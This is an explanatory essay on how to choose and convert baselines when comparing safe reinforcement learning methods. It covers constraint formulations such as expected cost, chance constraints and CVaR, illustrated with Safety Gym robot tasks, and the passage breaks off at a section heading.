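# Choosing Baselines for Safe Reinforcement Learning Comparisons

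## What a safe reinforcement learning comparison claims

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Researchers have used it for board games, video games and robots, mostly in simulation, where a bad action during learning harms nobody. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, in both training and deployment. A paper that proposes a new method in this field usually compares it with older methods, called baselines, in a table or a set of learning curves. Much of the case for the new method depends on these baselines.

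A baseline can be a poor choice because its designers built it for a different problem, and this mismatch is easy to miss. One small task is enough to introduce the definitions needed to see how it happens.

### A robot among hazards

The task comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments that *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced as a common testing ground. A small robot drives across a flat floor towards a marked goal. When it arrives, the simulator moves the goal and leaves the rest of the layout unchanged. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot can drive through without resistance.

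The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each time step, it receives sensor readings that describe the current state and picks an action, which here is how hard to drive and turn. Its policy assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. In current work, training changes the policy by adjusting the weights of a neural network.

At each step, the simulator returns a reward and a cost. The reward grows as the robot approaches the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, after which the simulator shuffles the layout and starts again. An episode's cost is therefore the number of steps on which the robot was in a hazard. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit, the average cost per episode that a policy may incur, at 25, so the robot may be in hazards for an average of 2.5 per cent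 of its steps.

Reward and cost conflict because the direct route often crosses a hazard. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this task in a faster simulator and plotted one episode for each of two agents. The agent trained on reward alone went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The agent trained under a cost limit went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals.

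Many algorithms discount future rewards and costs, which changes what a cost limit means. They multiply a reward or cost that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. This keeps infinite sums finite, as the theory requires. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard step 500 steps into the episode counts for about 0.7 per cent of one at the start. A robot that is in a hazard on 2.5 per cent of its steps, spread evenly, has an undiscounted episode cost of 25 but a discounted cost of only about 2.5. If the limit of 25 were applied to the discounted sum without rescaling, the robot could spend a quarter of every episode in hazards and stay within the limit. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted sums throughout. Tomilin and colleagues define their problem with discounted sums but report undiscounted ones.

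### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of the field states this kind of task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A CMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, a cost limit $d$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and the cost at step $t$. Every policy $\pi$ then has an expected reward and an expected cost:

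$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\bigr],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\bigr]$$

and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. The framework allows several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses this form, while Ray and colleagues combine every kind of unsafe contact into a single cost.

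The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over the randomness in the starting layout, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Nine episodes with no unsafe steps and a tenth with 250 average 25 unsafe steps per episode, which meets a limit of 25. Other constraint formulations cap the worst episodes, every episode or every step. The cap on the average also has more than one version. Tomilin and colleagues write the inequality for every starting state, while Achiam and colleagues average over starting states, which is less strict. The test in *CRAX* averages over 128 evaluation episodes, so it checks only the less strict version.

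Ray and colleagues give two reasons to set a limit on cost instead of subtracting cost from reward and training as usual. First, the designer has to run the training to find out how often the robot will enter a hazard under a given penalty weight. A weight that is too small yields an unsafe policy, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed weight at best controls only the final policy, and does nothing about harm during training. With a limit, such as 25 unsafe steps, the designer specifies the requirement directly. This still depends on having the right cost function, and Ray and colleagues discuss the complaint that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They answer that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions, and that a rule such as not striking a person carries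 over from one task to the next.

### The methods that recur

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is the usual starting point. It improves a policy in small steps by clipping, in its objective, the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, so that an update gains nothing from a large change. The objective does not include cost, so safety papers use plain PPO as an unconstrained reference, to show how much reward is available without a constraint and whether the limit restricts anything. If PPO stays under the limit, the task is a weak test of a constrained method. At the easiest level of the eight *CRAX* tasks, PPO finished under the limit on two, and on one of those it had the highest reward of all the methods that kept to the limit.

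The simplest change is to subtract cost from reward and run PPO on the difference, which Tomilin and colleagues call PPOCost. The weight of cost relative to reward stays fixed during training, so the cost settles at whatever level that weight produces.

PPO-Lagrangian makes the exchange rate adjustable. It trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and updates the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes, in the form that Kushwaha and colleagues give:

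$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. While the average cost is above the limit the penalty rises, and when the cost drops below the limit the penalty falls again.

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to satisfy the limit at every update. It uses data gathered with the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of nearby policies, meaning those inside a trust region, which caps how far the action probabilities may shift. It then moves to the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays within $d$. Because the estimates are accurate only near the current policy, the next policy can still violate the limit. The accompanying theorem bounds how far its expected cost can exceed the limit, and the bound loosens as the trust region grows.

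PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both address the average-cost problem written out above, whereas *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) is designed to keep the cost within the limit in every episode, with probability one. The method adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations, so the policy can grow more careful as the allowance runs down. Each unsafe step reduces the allowance, and once it falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the ordinary reward. The method is implemented as a wrapper around the environment, so it works with any ordinary learner, including PPO.

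In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and an algorithm turns it into a shield between the agent and its environment that blocks unsafe actions. The shield works with any learning algorithm. Unlike the methods above, shielding requires someone to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

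### From scattered tests to a shared one

When Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019, safe reinforcement learning had no standard set of environments. They complained that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to compare methods and decide which lines of research deserved effort. Some researchers judged by eye which learning curve had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state during training. An earlier collection of small grid-world puzzles for AI safety included only one environment meant for measuring progress on safe exploration.

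Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, which has three robots (a point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker) and three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each pairing of robot and task comes with two levels of hazards, which makes 18 test environments, and nine more environments without hazards help with debugging. Layouts change every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. Ray and colleagues also published results for PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and two related algorithms as baselines for later work, and recommended a way of scoring them.

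The Safety Gym environments report a cost at every step but do not specify a constraint formulation or a cost limit. Ray and colleagues regarded the formulation as part of the algorithm and thought the human designer should choose the limit. For their own experiments, they constrained expected cost per episode, with a limit of 25. Seven years later, Tomilin and colleagues still use that limit, on partly new tasks.

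Other suites followed quickly. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, counted Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning and described a variant on a different physics engine. The package that linked Safety Gym to its physics simulator received no updates or support after 2021, which was one reason Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They also added robots, tasks and multi-agent settings, and published a library of 16 algorithms with it. *CRAX* moves the simulation onto graphics processors. Its full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent run on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

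Expected cumulative cost became the usual formulation to test. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely adopted, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most CMDP methods optimise cumulative cost. Other formulations have also attracted many methods. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) include a table of representative work with 22 entries under expected cumulative cost and 24 under six other formulations combined. But they note that the widely used libraries mostly implement methods for two formulations, the limit on average cost and the limit on every episode. An author who wants a working baseline quickly will take one of those, whatever problem the new method addresses.

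### Three things a results table can be evidence for

The result is a table that compares methods for different problems by one rule. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian and a PPO version of Sauté RL on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and called a policy safe when its average episode cost stayed below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 cases and Sauté RL in 6. The conclusion a reader can draw from these results depends on the claim being tested.

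The claim may be that an algorithm solves the same problem better. The baselines must then be methods for that problem, with the same constraint formulation, cost limit and information about the environment, so that any difference in results is due to the algorithm and how carefully it was tuned. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian can be fairly compared in this way. Ray and colleagues found that CPO exceeded the limit in virtually all their environments while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it, which contradicted what Achiam and colleagues had reported on other tasks. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. The results of even a well-matched comparison may therefore not hold on new tasks.

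Sauté RL's result of six out of 24 is harder to interpret. The method aims to keep every episode's cost under 25, which would also keep the average under 25. In the 18 failures, the method as implemented there therefore missed its own stricter target too, provided both limits count cost without discounting. These failures are not evidence that the average is the better quantity to limit.

A different claim is that one problem formulation suits an application better than another. Wachi and colleagues treat choosing a formulation and optimising a policy as separate steps, and the argument for a formulation has to come largely from the application. Sootla and colleagues argue for a stricter constraint than one on average cost, because landing an aircraft safely with probability 0.99 may not be good enough, and keeping a car in its lane only on average could be catastrophic. A benchmark ranking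 can't settle whether they are right, but an experiment can measure how much reward is lost under the stricter constraint and how much harm it prevents. The baseline for that experiment is the same learner, with the same network and training time, under the average-cost constraint. I would hesitate to believe the result without a second run of that baseline at a lower cost limit, because lowering the limit may give the same protection.

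The same goes for methods such as *TRC* (2023), which limits the mean cost of the worst share of episodes. *TRC* notes that CPO constrains the expected cost instead, so a lower cost than CPO's in those episodes would be little evidence of a better algorithm.

Finally, a paper may claim that a whole system behaves better in use. A shielded robot, for example, combines a learner, a formal specification and a model of unsafe actions. The baseline should be whatever the operator would otherwise install, which may be a conventional controller that does not learn. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* for such comparisons. It gives methods from control theory the equations of motion they need, and it can inject the same disturbances into every test. Unequal prior knowledge is acceptable here because the knowledge is part of what the operator gets, but the paper has to list it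 and credit any improvement to the whole system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports that in most cases the shield even improved learning performance. Attributing such a gain to the shield requires running the same learner without it, while attributing it to the learner requires putting the same shield around a different learner.

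## When one safety constraint can stand in for another

Often no working baseline exists for the exact constraint a researcher needs. A researcher whose new method keeps the chance of failure below 5 per cent may find only code that limits average cost. They will either run that code unchanged or convert the 5 per cent into a limit on average cost. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which policies each constraint allows. Two invented policies show how much this can differ under a single cost limit of 25.

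Policy A earns a reward of 80 and incurs a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B earns a reward of 100. It incurs no cost in 90 per cent of episodes and a cost of 150 in the other 10 per cent, which gives a mean of 15. If the expected cost must stay within 25, both policies are feasible and B is better because it earns more reward. If the cost of every episode must stay within 25, only A is feasible. The same is true if at most 5 per cent of episodes may exceed 25, because 10 per cent of B's do.

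No limit on average cost makes A the winner. A has the higher mean cost, so lowering the limit excludes A first. A limit of 18 excludes only A, and a limit below 15 excludes both.

Trained agents sometimes behave like B. Sootla and colleagues built a double-pendulum task, in which an agent balances two linked rods, so that keeping the cost low also keeps the reward low. They trained agents on it with CPO and with TRPO-Lagrangian, which applies the PPO-Lagrangian scheme to TRPO, an older relative of PPO. Both met the limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others, and the cost of individual episodes varied widely.

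### Seven constraints in three groups

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues collect seven constraint formulations. The table keeps the CMDP notation and adds $U$ for a set of unsafe states, $\delta$ for a permitted probability, and $d_t$ for a limit that applies only at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| What the limit applies to | Formulation | Constraint |
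|---|---|---|
| An expectation | Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\bigr]\le d$ |
| An expectation | Expected unsafe visits | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in U]\bigr]\le d$ |
| An expectation | Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t]\le d_t$ for every $t$ |
| The probability of ever being unsafe | Joint chance constraint | $\Pr_\pi\bigl[s_t\in U\text{ for some }t\bigr]\le\delta$ |
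| Every episode or step | Total cost in every episode | $\Pr_\pi\bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\le d\bigr]=1$ |
| Every episode or step | Fixed limit at every step | $\Pr_\pi[c_t\le d]=1$ for every $t$ |
| Every episode or step | Varying limit at every step | $\Pr_\pi[c_t\le d_t]=1$ for every $t$ |

Expected total cost is the ordinary CMDP constraint. Expected unsafe visits is the special case in which the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, which is how Safety Gym assigns cost for hazards. The joint chance constraint treats an episode as a failure if the agent is unsafe at any step, so one step in a hazard counts the same as a hundred steps. Wachi and colleagues illustrate the varying limit with a car on a road where the speed limit changes.

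The table does not list the requirement that at most 5 per cent of episodes may exceed a cost of 25, but this becomes a joint chance constraint if the state records the cost so far and $U$ contains every state in which that cost is above 25. The survey also mentions limits on the variance of the return, a requirement that the agent can always get back to a safe starting state, and rules in temporal logic or plain language, but it does not fit these into its theory.

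### When two constraints have the same feasible policies

Wachi and colleagues define two relations between formulations. A formulation X can be *transformed* into a formulation Y if, for every constraint in form X, some constraint in form Y has exactly the same feasible policies. Y is a *conservative approximation* of X if, for every constraint in form X, some constraint in form Y has feasible policies that all satisfy the original constraint.

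A transformation leaves the best policy unchanged. A conservative approximation preserves safety but may lose reward, and its definition doesn't limit how much, so even a constraint that no policy can satisfy would qualify.

The survey's three theorems use these relations:

- Expected total cost and expected unsafe visits can both be transformed into expected cost at each step.
- Total cost in every episode and a fixed limit at every step can both be transformed into a varying limit at every step.
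- Expected cost at each step is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint.

If the theorems hold as stated, two per-step methods could cover the whole table, one for constraints that hold in expectation and one for constraints that hold with certainty. The survey calls such methods promising, on the grounds that single-step constraints are easier to handle than cumulative ones. The step from a cumulative limit to per-step limits needs a closer look, though, before the theorems are used to justify substituting one baseline for another.

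The proofs define the allowance that remains when the agent reaches step $t$:

$$z_t=\gamma^{-t}\Bigl(d-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{k}c_k\Bigr).$$

Within one episode, the total cost stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t\le z_t$ at every step, because cost is never negative and so the remaining allowance never grows. The survey therefore uses $z_t$ as the per-step limit when the constraint is on total cost in every episode. When the constraint is on expected total cost, it uses $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$, the average of $z_t$ over episodes.

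Both equivalences hold for any given policy, but a designer can't fix the limits in advance because they depend on the cost the policy has already accumulated. The survey defines the limits in a per-step formulation as a list of constants, which can't vary with that cost.

Suppose an episode has two steps, the state records only the current step, and at each step the agent chooses between a free action and one that costs 1. The undiscounted total cost may not exceed 1. A policy that takes the costly action only at the first step is feasible, and so is one that takes it only at the second. Any constants that allow both policies must allow the costly action at each step, so they also allow a policy that takes it twice, for a total cost of 2. Changing the cost function would not help, because at each step this policy takes the same action as one of the feasible policies.

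Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of the problem. In their version of the varying limit, the agent learns the limit for a step only when it reaches that step, so $z_t$ is a legitimate choice for total cost in every episode. They claim the same for expected unsafe visits, but there the limit contains an expectation over everything the policy might have done earlier, which an agent cannot observe mid-episode. They also place the usual limits on expected cumulative cost outside the scope of their problem, although expected unsafe visits is such a limit with a cost of 0 or 1. Their claim is therefore reliable only for total cost in every episode.

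### Putting the allowance into the state

The remedy is to let the state that the agent observes carry the remaining allowance, as in Sauté RL. Sootla and colleagues update $z_t$ after each step:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d.$$

The new value depends only on the old value and the current cost, so the enlarged problem is still Markov. In the two-step example, the agent reaches the second step with an allowance of either 1 or 0. Forbidding the costly action only when the allowance is 0 excludes the bad policy and still permits the good ones. The constraint also has the same form whatever the policy's history, requiring that $z_t$ never fall below zero.

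Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty for a negative allowance is infinite, and some optimal policy avoids that penalty, the policy also solves the original problem with total cost limited in every episode. Software needs a finite penalty, so an implementation of Sauté RL only approximates the infinite-penalty problem, and how closely depends on the penalty chosen. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. On the double pendulum with a limit of 40, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with outlying costs. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems during training.

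They also tested removing the extra observation while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent became overcautious because it could not tell how much more cost it could incur. Its costs fell far below the limit, and it did the task much worse. On a single-pendulum task, removing the observation did little harm. Every test episode began near the same position, so the remaining allowance at any given step was about the same and a constant could stand in for it.

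An author who adapts a per-step method as a baseline for a constraint on total cost in every episode should therefore give it $z_t$ as an input. Otherwise the baseline may lose reward for a reason unrelated to its algorithm.

The same remedy does not turn a constraint on expected total cost into a useful per-step constraint. A constraint on expected total cost lets a policy offset a high-cost episode with low-cost ones, and the allowance left in one episode carries no information about the others. A formal conversion records the running total of cost in the state, treats that total as the cost of each step, and limits its expectation to $d$ at every step. This is correct, but it only restates the cumulative limit, so a per-step method gains nothing from it.

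Per-step limits can also leave the agent with no safe action. In an example from Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, the limit at some step is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5. Their algorithm relies on an emergency stop that resets the environment before this happens, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian do not have.

### What conversions cost

If no exact translation is available, a conservative one keeps the guarantee but gives up reward. The simplest divides the allowance equally between the steps, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 0.025 per step. A policy that crosses a hazard during the same 20 steps of every episode, with a cost of 1 at each, has an acceptable total cost of 20. But its expected cost at each of those steps is 40 times the per-step limit. If the per-step limit must hold with certainty and the cost is always 0 or 1, a limit of 0.025 rules out every unsafe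 step, which reduces the effective allowance from 25 to 0.

The survey's theorem about the joint chance constraint rests on Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the steps of an episode, this gives

$$\Pr_\pi\bigl[s_t\in U\text{ for some }t\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_t\Pr_\pi[s_t\in U]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\text{number of unsafe steps}\bigr].$$

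The chance that an episode contains any unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.05 on the expected number therefore also caps that chance at 0.05, and a method such as PPO-Lagrangian can work with the expectation. The two quantities are equal only if an episode never contains more than one unsafe step. Suppose a robot enters a hazard at most once per episode and always needs ten unsafe steps to get out. The expected number of unsafe steps is then ten times the chance of a failure, so the 0.05 limit restricts that chance to 0.005. If the new method is allowed to fail in 5 per cent of episodes and the baseline in only 0.5 per cent, the new method could get more reward even with an identical learner.

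Counting a failure only once removes this gap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) set the cost to 1 when the agent first enters the unsafe set and to 0 otherwise. An episode's total cost is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. They assume that an agent that enters the unsafe set never leaves it, as when a two-legged robot falls over. In Safety Gym, the robot can drive out of a hazard, so using this cost there would require adding a bit to the state to record whether the robot has already been in one.

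Both papers led by Wachi describe the joint chance constraint as very hard to solve directly. But if each episode counts at most one violation, without discounting, it is an ordinary CMDP constraint, and CPO or PPO-Lagrangian can run on it without modification. The agent still has to learn from this sparse signal.

Discounting brings a gap back, this time in the unsafe direction. Wagener and colleagues show that the expected discounted cost equals a weighted average of failure probabilities over different horizons:

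$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\Bigr]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h}\gamma^h\,\Pr_\pi\bigl[\text{failure within }h\text{ steps}\bigr].$$

They define their chance constraint as this average, so their problem and its CMDP version match. For limiting failures over a whole episode, the average puts too much weight on the early steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure at step 300 adds only 0.049 to the discounted cost, so a policy that fails at step 300 in every episode would meet a limit of 0.05.

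A limit on the share of episodes that reach a certain cost calls for a different inequality. Write $C$ for the undiscounted cost of an episode. Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative, gives

$$\Pr_\pi[C\ge 25]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]}{25}.$$

To guarantee that at most 5 per cent of episodes reach a cost of 25, the expected cost must be no more than $0.05\times 25=1.25$. No higher limit would give the guarantee for all policies, since a policy with a cost of exactly 25 in 5 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 1.25. Policy A's cost never reaches 25, but its mean is 20, which is 16 times the converted limit. Policy B also exceeds the limit. A baseline under this conversion has to find a third policy, which must be much more cautious than A and will probably earn less reward.

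Combining the single charge with the allowance in the state gives an exact conversion here too. The designer sets the cost to 1 at the step where the running total first reaches 25, and to 0 otherwise, and limits the expected undiscounted charge to 0.05. Policy A then has an expected charge of 0 and policy B has one of 0.1, so A passes and B fails, as they should under the original requirement. This takes a small wrapper around the environment and no change to the baseline's algorithm. If the baseline can't learn from such a sparse signal, the author can use Markov's inequality instead and report that the baseline worked under a stricter constraint.

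### A conversion on a humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The stated requirement is a chance constraint that the robot should stay within a safe set for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The humanoid is safe while squatting if the base of its body stays at least 0.4 metres above the ground, and the drone is safe if it stays at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and the edge of the arena.

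Mestres and colleagues found that training on the exact constraint, which labels each whole episode safe or unsafe, tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They instead assigned a cost to every step. In an episode of $N$ steps, an unsafe step costs $1-\delta/N$ and a safe one costs $-\delta/N$, and the expected sum must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, so by Boole's inequality the probability of any unsafe step in the episode is also at most $\delta$. The cost they used in training is the same on unsafe steps but slightly higher on safe steps near the boundary, which encourages the robot to stay away from it.

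Training went better with $\gamma<1$, so they worked out what discounting does to the guarantee:

$$\Pr_\pi[\text{safe throughout}]\ge 1-\delta\,\kappa(\gamma),\qquad \kappa(\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma^{N}}{N(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{N-1}}.$$

Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1 and the chance constraint holds as intended. With discounting, the guaranteed probability drops by $\delta(\kappa-1)$, which goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1 for a fixed episode length.

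At the experiments' settings, the error term is too large for the formula to guarantee anything. The humanoid's policy acts 50 times a second in ten-second episodes, so $N$ is 500. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 30 and the error term is about 2.9, which makes the formula's lower bound on the probability minus 2. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and $\delta=0.05$, the error term is about 115.

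A sharper proof would not close this gap. With the humanoid's settings and the plain version of the cost, a policy that is unsafe on the last two steps of every episode satisfies the converted constraint but breaks the original one every time. Those two steps together contribute 0.013 after discounting, which is below the allowance of 0.020 for the whole episode.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. One reason may be that their code estimates cost from segments of 24 or 32 steps that can begin anywhere in an episode, which gives late failures more weight in training than the formula implies. Their correction, dividing the per-step allowance $\delta/N$ by $\kappa$, restores the guarantee and would make the constraint about 30 times tighter for the humanoid and about 2,300 times tighter for the drone.

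For squatting, they compared their method with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with a fixed penalty, and scored each on reward and the share of episodes with at least one violation. Their method violated less often than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Its reward was higher than CPO's and very close to PPO-Lagrangian's, and PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well. CPO ran with a limit of 0 on discounted cost, while PPO-Lagrangian limited the mean cost per step. Mean cost per step is not the same quantity as the share of episodes with a violation, so a reader would have to check that these limits held the baselines to the same chance of a violation before crediting the algorithm.

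### Reading a comparison across formulations

Results tables often score a method by a constraint other than its own, without converting between the two. Such a table is still informative if one constraint is stricter than the other, meaning that every policy that satisfies the stricter constraint also satisfies the looser one. For example, requiring a total cost of at most 25 in every episode is stricter than requiring an expected total cost of at most 25. The best reward under the stricter constraint cannot exceed the best reward under the looser one, because the looser constraint allows every policy that the stricter one allows.

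When a benchmark scores a method by a looser constraint than the one it was designed to meet, the method may earn less reward because of its stricter constraint rather than its algorithm. For example, a method that perfectly solves the problem of limiting total cost in every episode returns policy A, which earns 20 less reward than policy B. The stricter constraint cannot explain violations, because any method that breaks the looser constraint has also broken its own. Those violations come from poor optimisation, poor tuning or an approximation such as a finite penalty.

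When a benchmark scores a looser method by the stricter constraint, violations and a higher reward are both expected. Even a perfect method for expected cost returns policy B, which breaks the limit in 10 per cent of episodes. A lower reward would be more informative, because if the stricter method actually satisfies its constraint and still earns more, the formulation cannot be the reason. The looser method then has a weakness in its algorithm, tuning or training time.

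In their Safety Gym experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the point robot's cost limit at 20, the average cost of an agent trained without any constraint. At that level, a limit on average cost restricts almost nothing, while a limit on every episode rules out the costlier part of the unconstrained agent's behavior. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian reduced the average cost and earned more reward on average than Sauté RL, but they exceeded the limit in many episodes, while Sauté RL exceeded it in only a few. Apart from those few episodes, the same results would occur if every algorithm solved its own problem perfectly, so the experiment provides evidence about the two constraints but little evidence about which algorithm is better. A more advanced Lagrangian baseline trained more stably but ended up close to TRPO-Lagrangian, which Sootla and colleagues similarly attribute to its solving a completely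 different problem from theirs.

The rule applies only when both constraints use the same cost function and the same limit. A method that discounts cost in training can meet its own target and still exceed an undiscounted limit. With undiscounted costs, a limit of 1 on the total is stricter than a limit of 1 on each step, although per-step constraints are usually thought of as stricter. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, constraints on expected total cost, total cost in every episode and cost at every step all allow the same policies, because average cost can be zero only if practically every step of every episode costs nothing. A comparison at a limit of zero is therefore matched across these three formulations.

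The rule generally fails for a chance limit and an expected-cost limit because neither is stricter than the other. Policy B has a mean cost of 15 and meets an expected-cost limit of 25, but 10 per cent of its episodes exceed 25, so it breaks a 5 per cent chance limit. A policy that costs 24 in 95 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in the rest meets the chance limit, but its mean cost is 72.8, almost three times the expected-cost limit. If a chance-constrained method exceeds an average-cost limit, or PPO-Lagrangian exceeds a chance limit, the formulation alone may be responsible, as it may be for a difference in reward in either direction. Comparing the algorithms requires giving both the same constraint, through the single charge or a conversion with a known trade-off. A limit of 25 on conditional value at risk over the worst 5 per cent of episodes is stricter than both limits, so the rule does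 apply to a method with that constraint.

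## Average cost against tail risk

Policy B meets a limit of 25 on average cost because its free episodes offset the 10 per cent that cost 150. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst episodes only. Let $C$ be the undiscounted cost of an episode, and let the tail fraction $\alpha$ be the share of episodes that counts as the worst. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define

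$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(q)\,dq,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$. At $q=0.9$, for example, it is the cost that 90 per cent of episodes do not exceed. They test each policy for 100 episodes with $\alpha=0.1$, so their estimate is the mean cost of the ten costliest episodes.

The worst 10 per cent of policy B's episodes each have a cost of 150, so its CVaR at that tail fraction is 150. The worst half also includes episodes with zero cost, which bring the CVaR at that fraction down to 30. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode, so its CVaR is 20 at any tail fraction.

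| Tail fraction | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B | Feasible under a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 150 | A |
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | A |
| 0.8 | 20 | 18.75 | A and B |
| 1 (the mean) | 20 | 15 | A and B |

Policy B is feasible at tail fractions of 0.6 and above, where it is the better policy because it earns more reward. Two papers with the same CVaR limit of 25 can therefore rank the policies differently if they use different tail fractions.

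The notation makes this worse, because some papers use $\alpha$ for the tail fraction and others use it for the complement. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, set $\alpha$ to 0.9 to mean the worst 10 per cent, and they warn that some earlier work does the opposite. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the "confidence level" $\epsilon$ is the tail fraction itself. If someone copies a setting of 0.9 into code that expects a tail fraction, the baseline will average over the worst 90 per cent of episodes. Policy B then passes, with a CVaR of 16.7 instead of 150.

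CPO and PPO-Lagrangian can still serve as baselines for a CVaR constraint, because CVaR has a second form, given here with $\alpha$ as the tail fraction:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_u\Bigl\{u+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C-u,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

For a fixed $u$, this contains an ordinary expectation. A wrapper around the environment can ignore the first $u$ units of cost in each episode, count the rest as excess, and limit the expected excess to $\alpha(25-u)$. Every policy that meets this limit has a CVaR of at most 25. With $u=20$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the limit is 0.5, so policy A passes with an expected excess of 0 and policy B fails with 13. A poor choice of $u$ makes the baseline too cautious. For example, setting $u=0$ limits average cost to 2.5, which excludes A as well. The baseline therefore requires a search over $u$, and the state has to record the cost so far, as it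 does in Sauté RL.

### Mean and tail in trained agents

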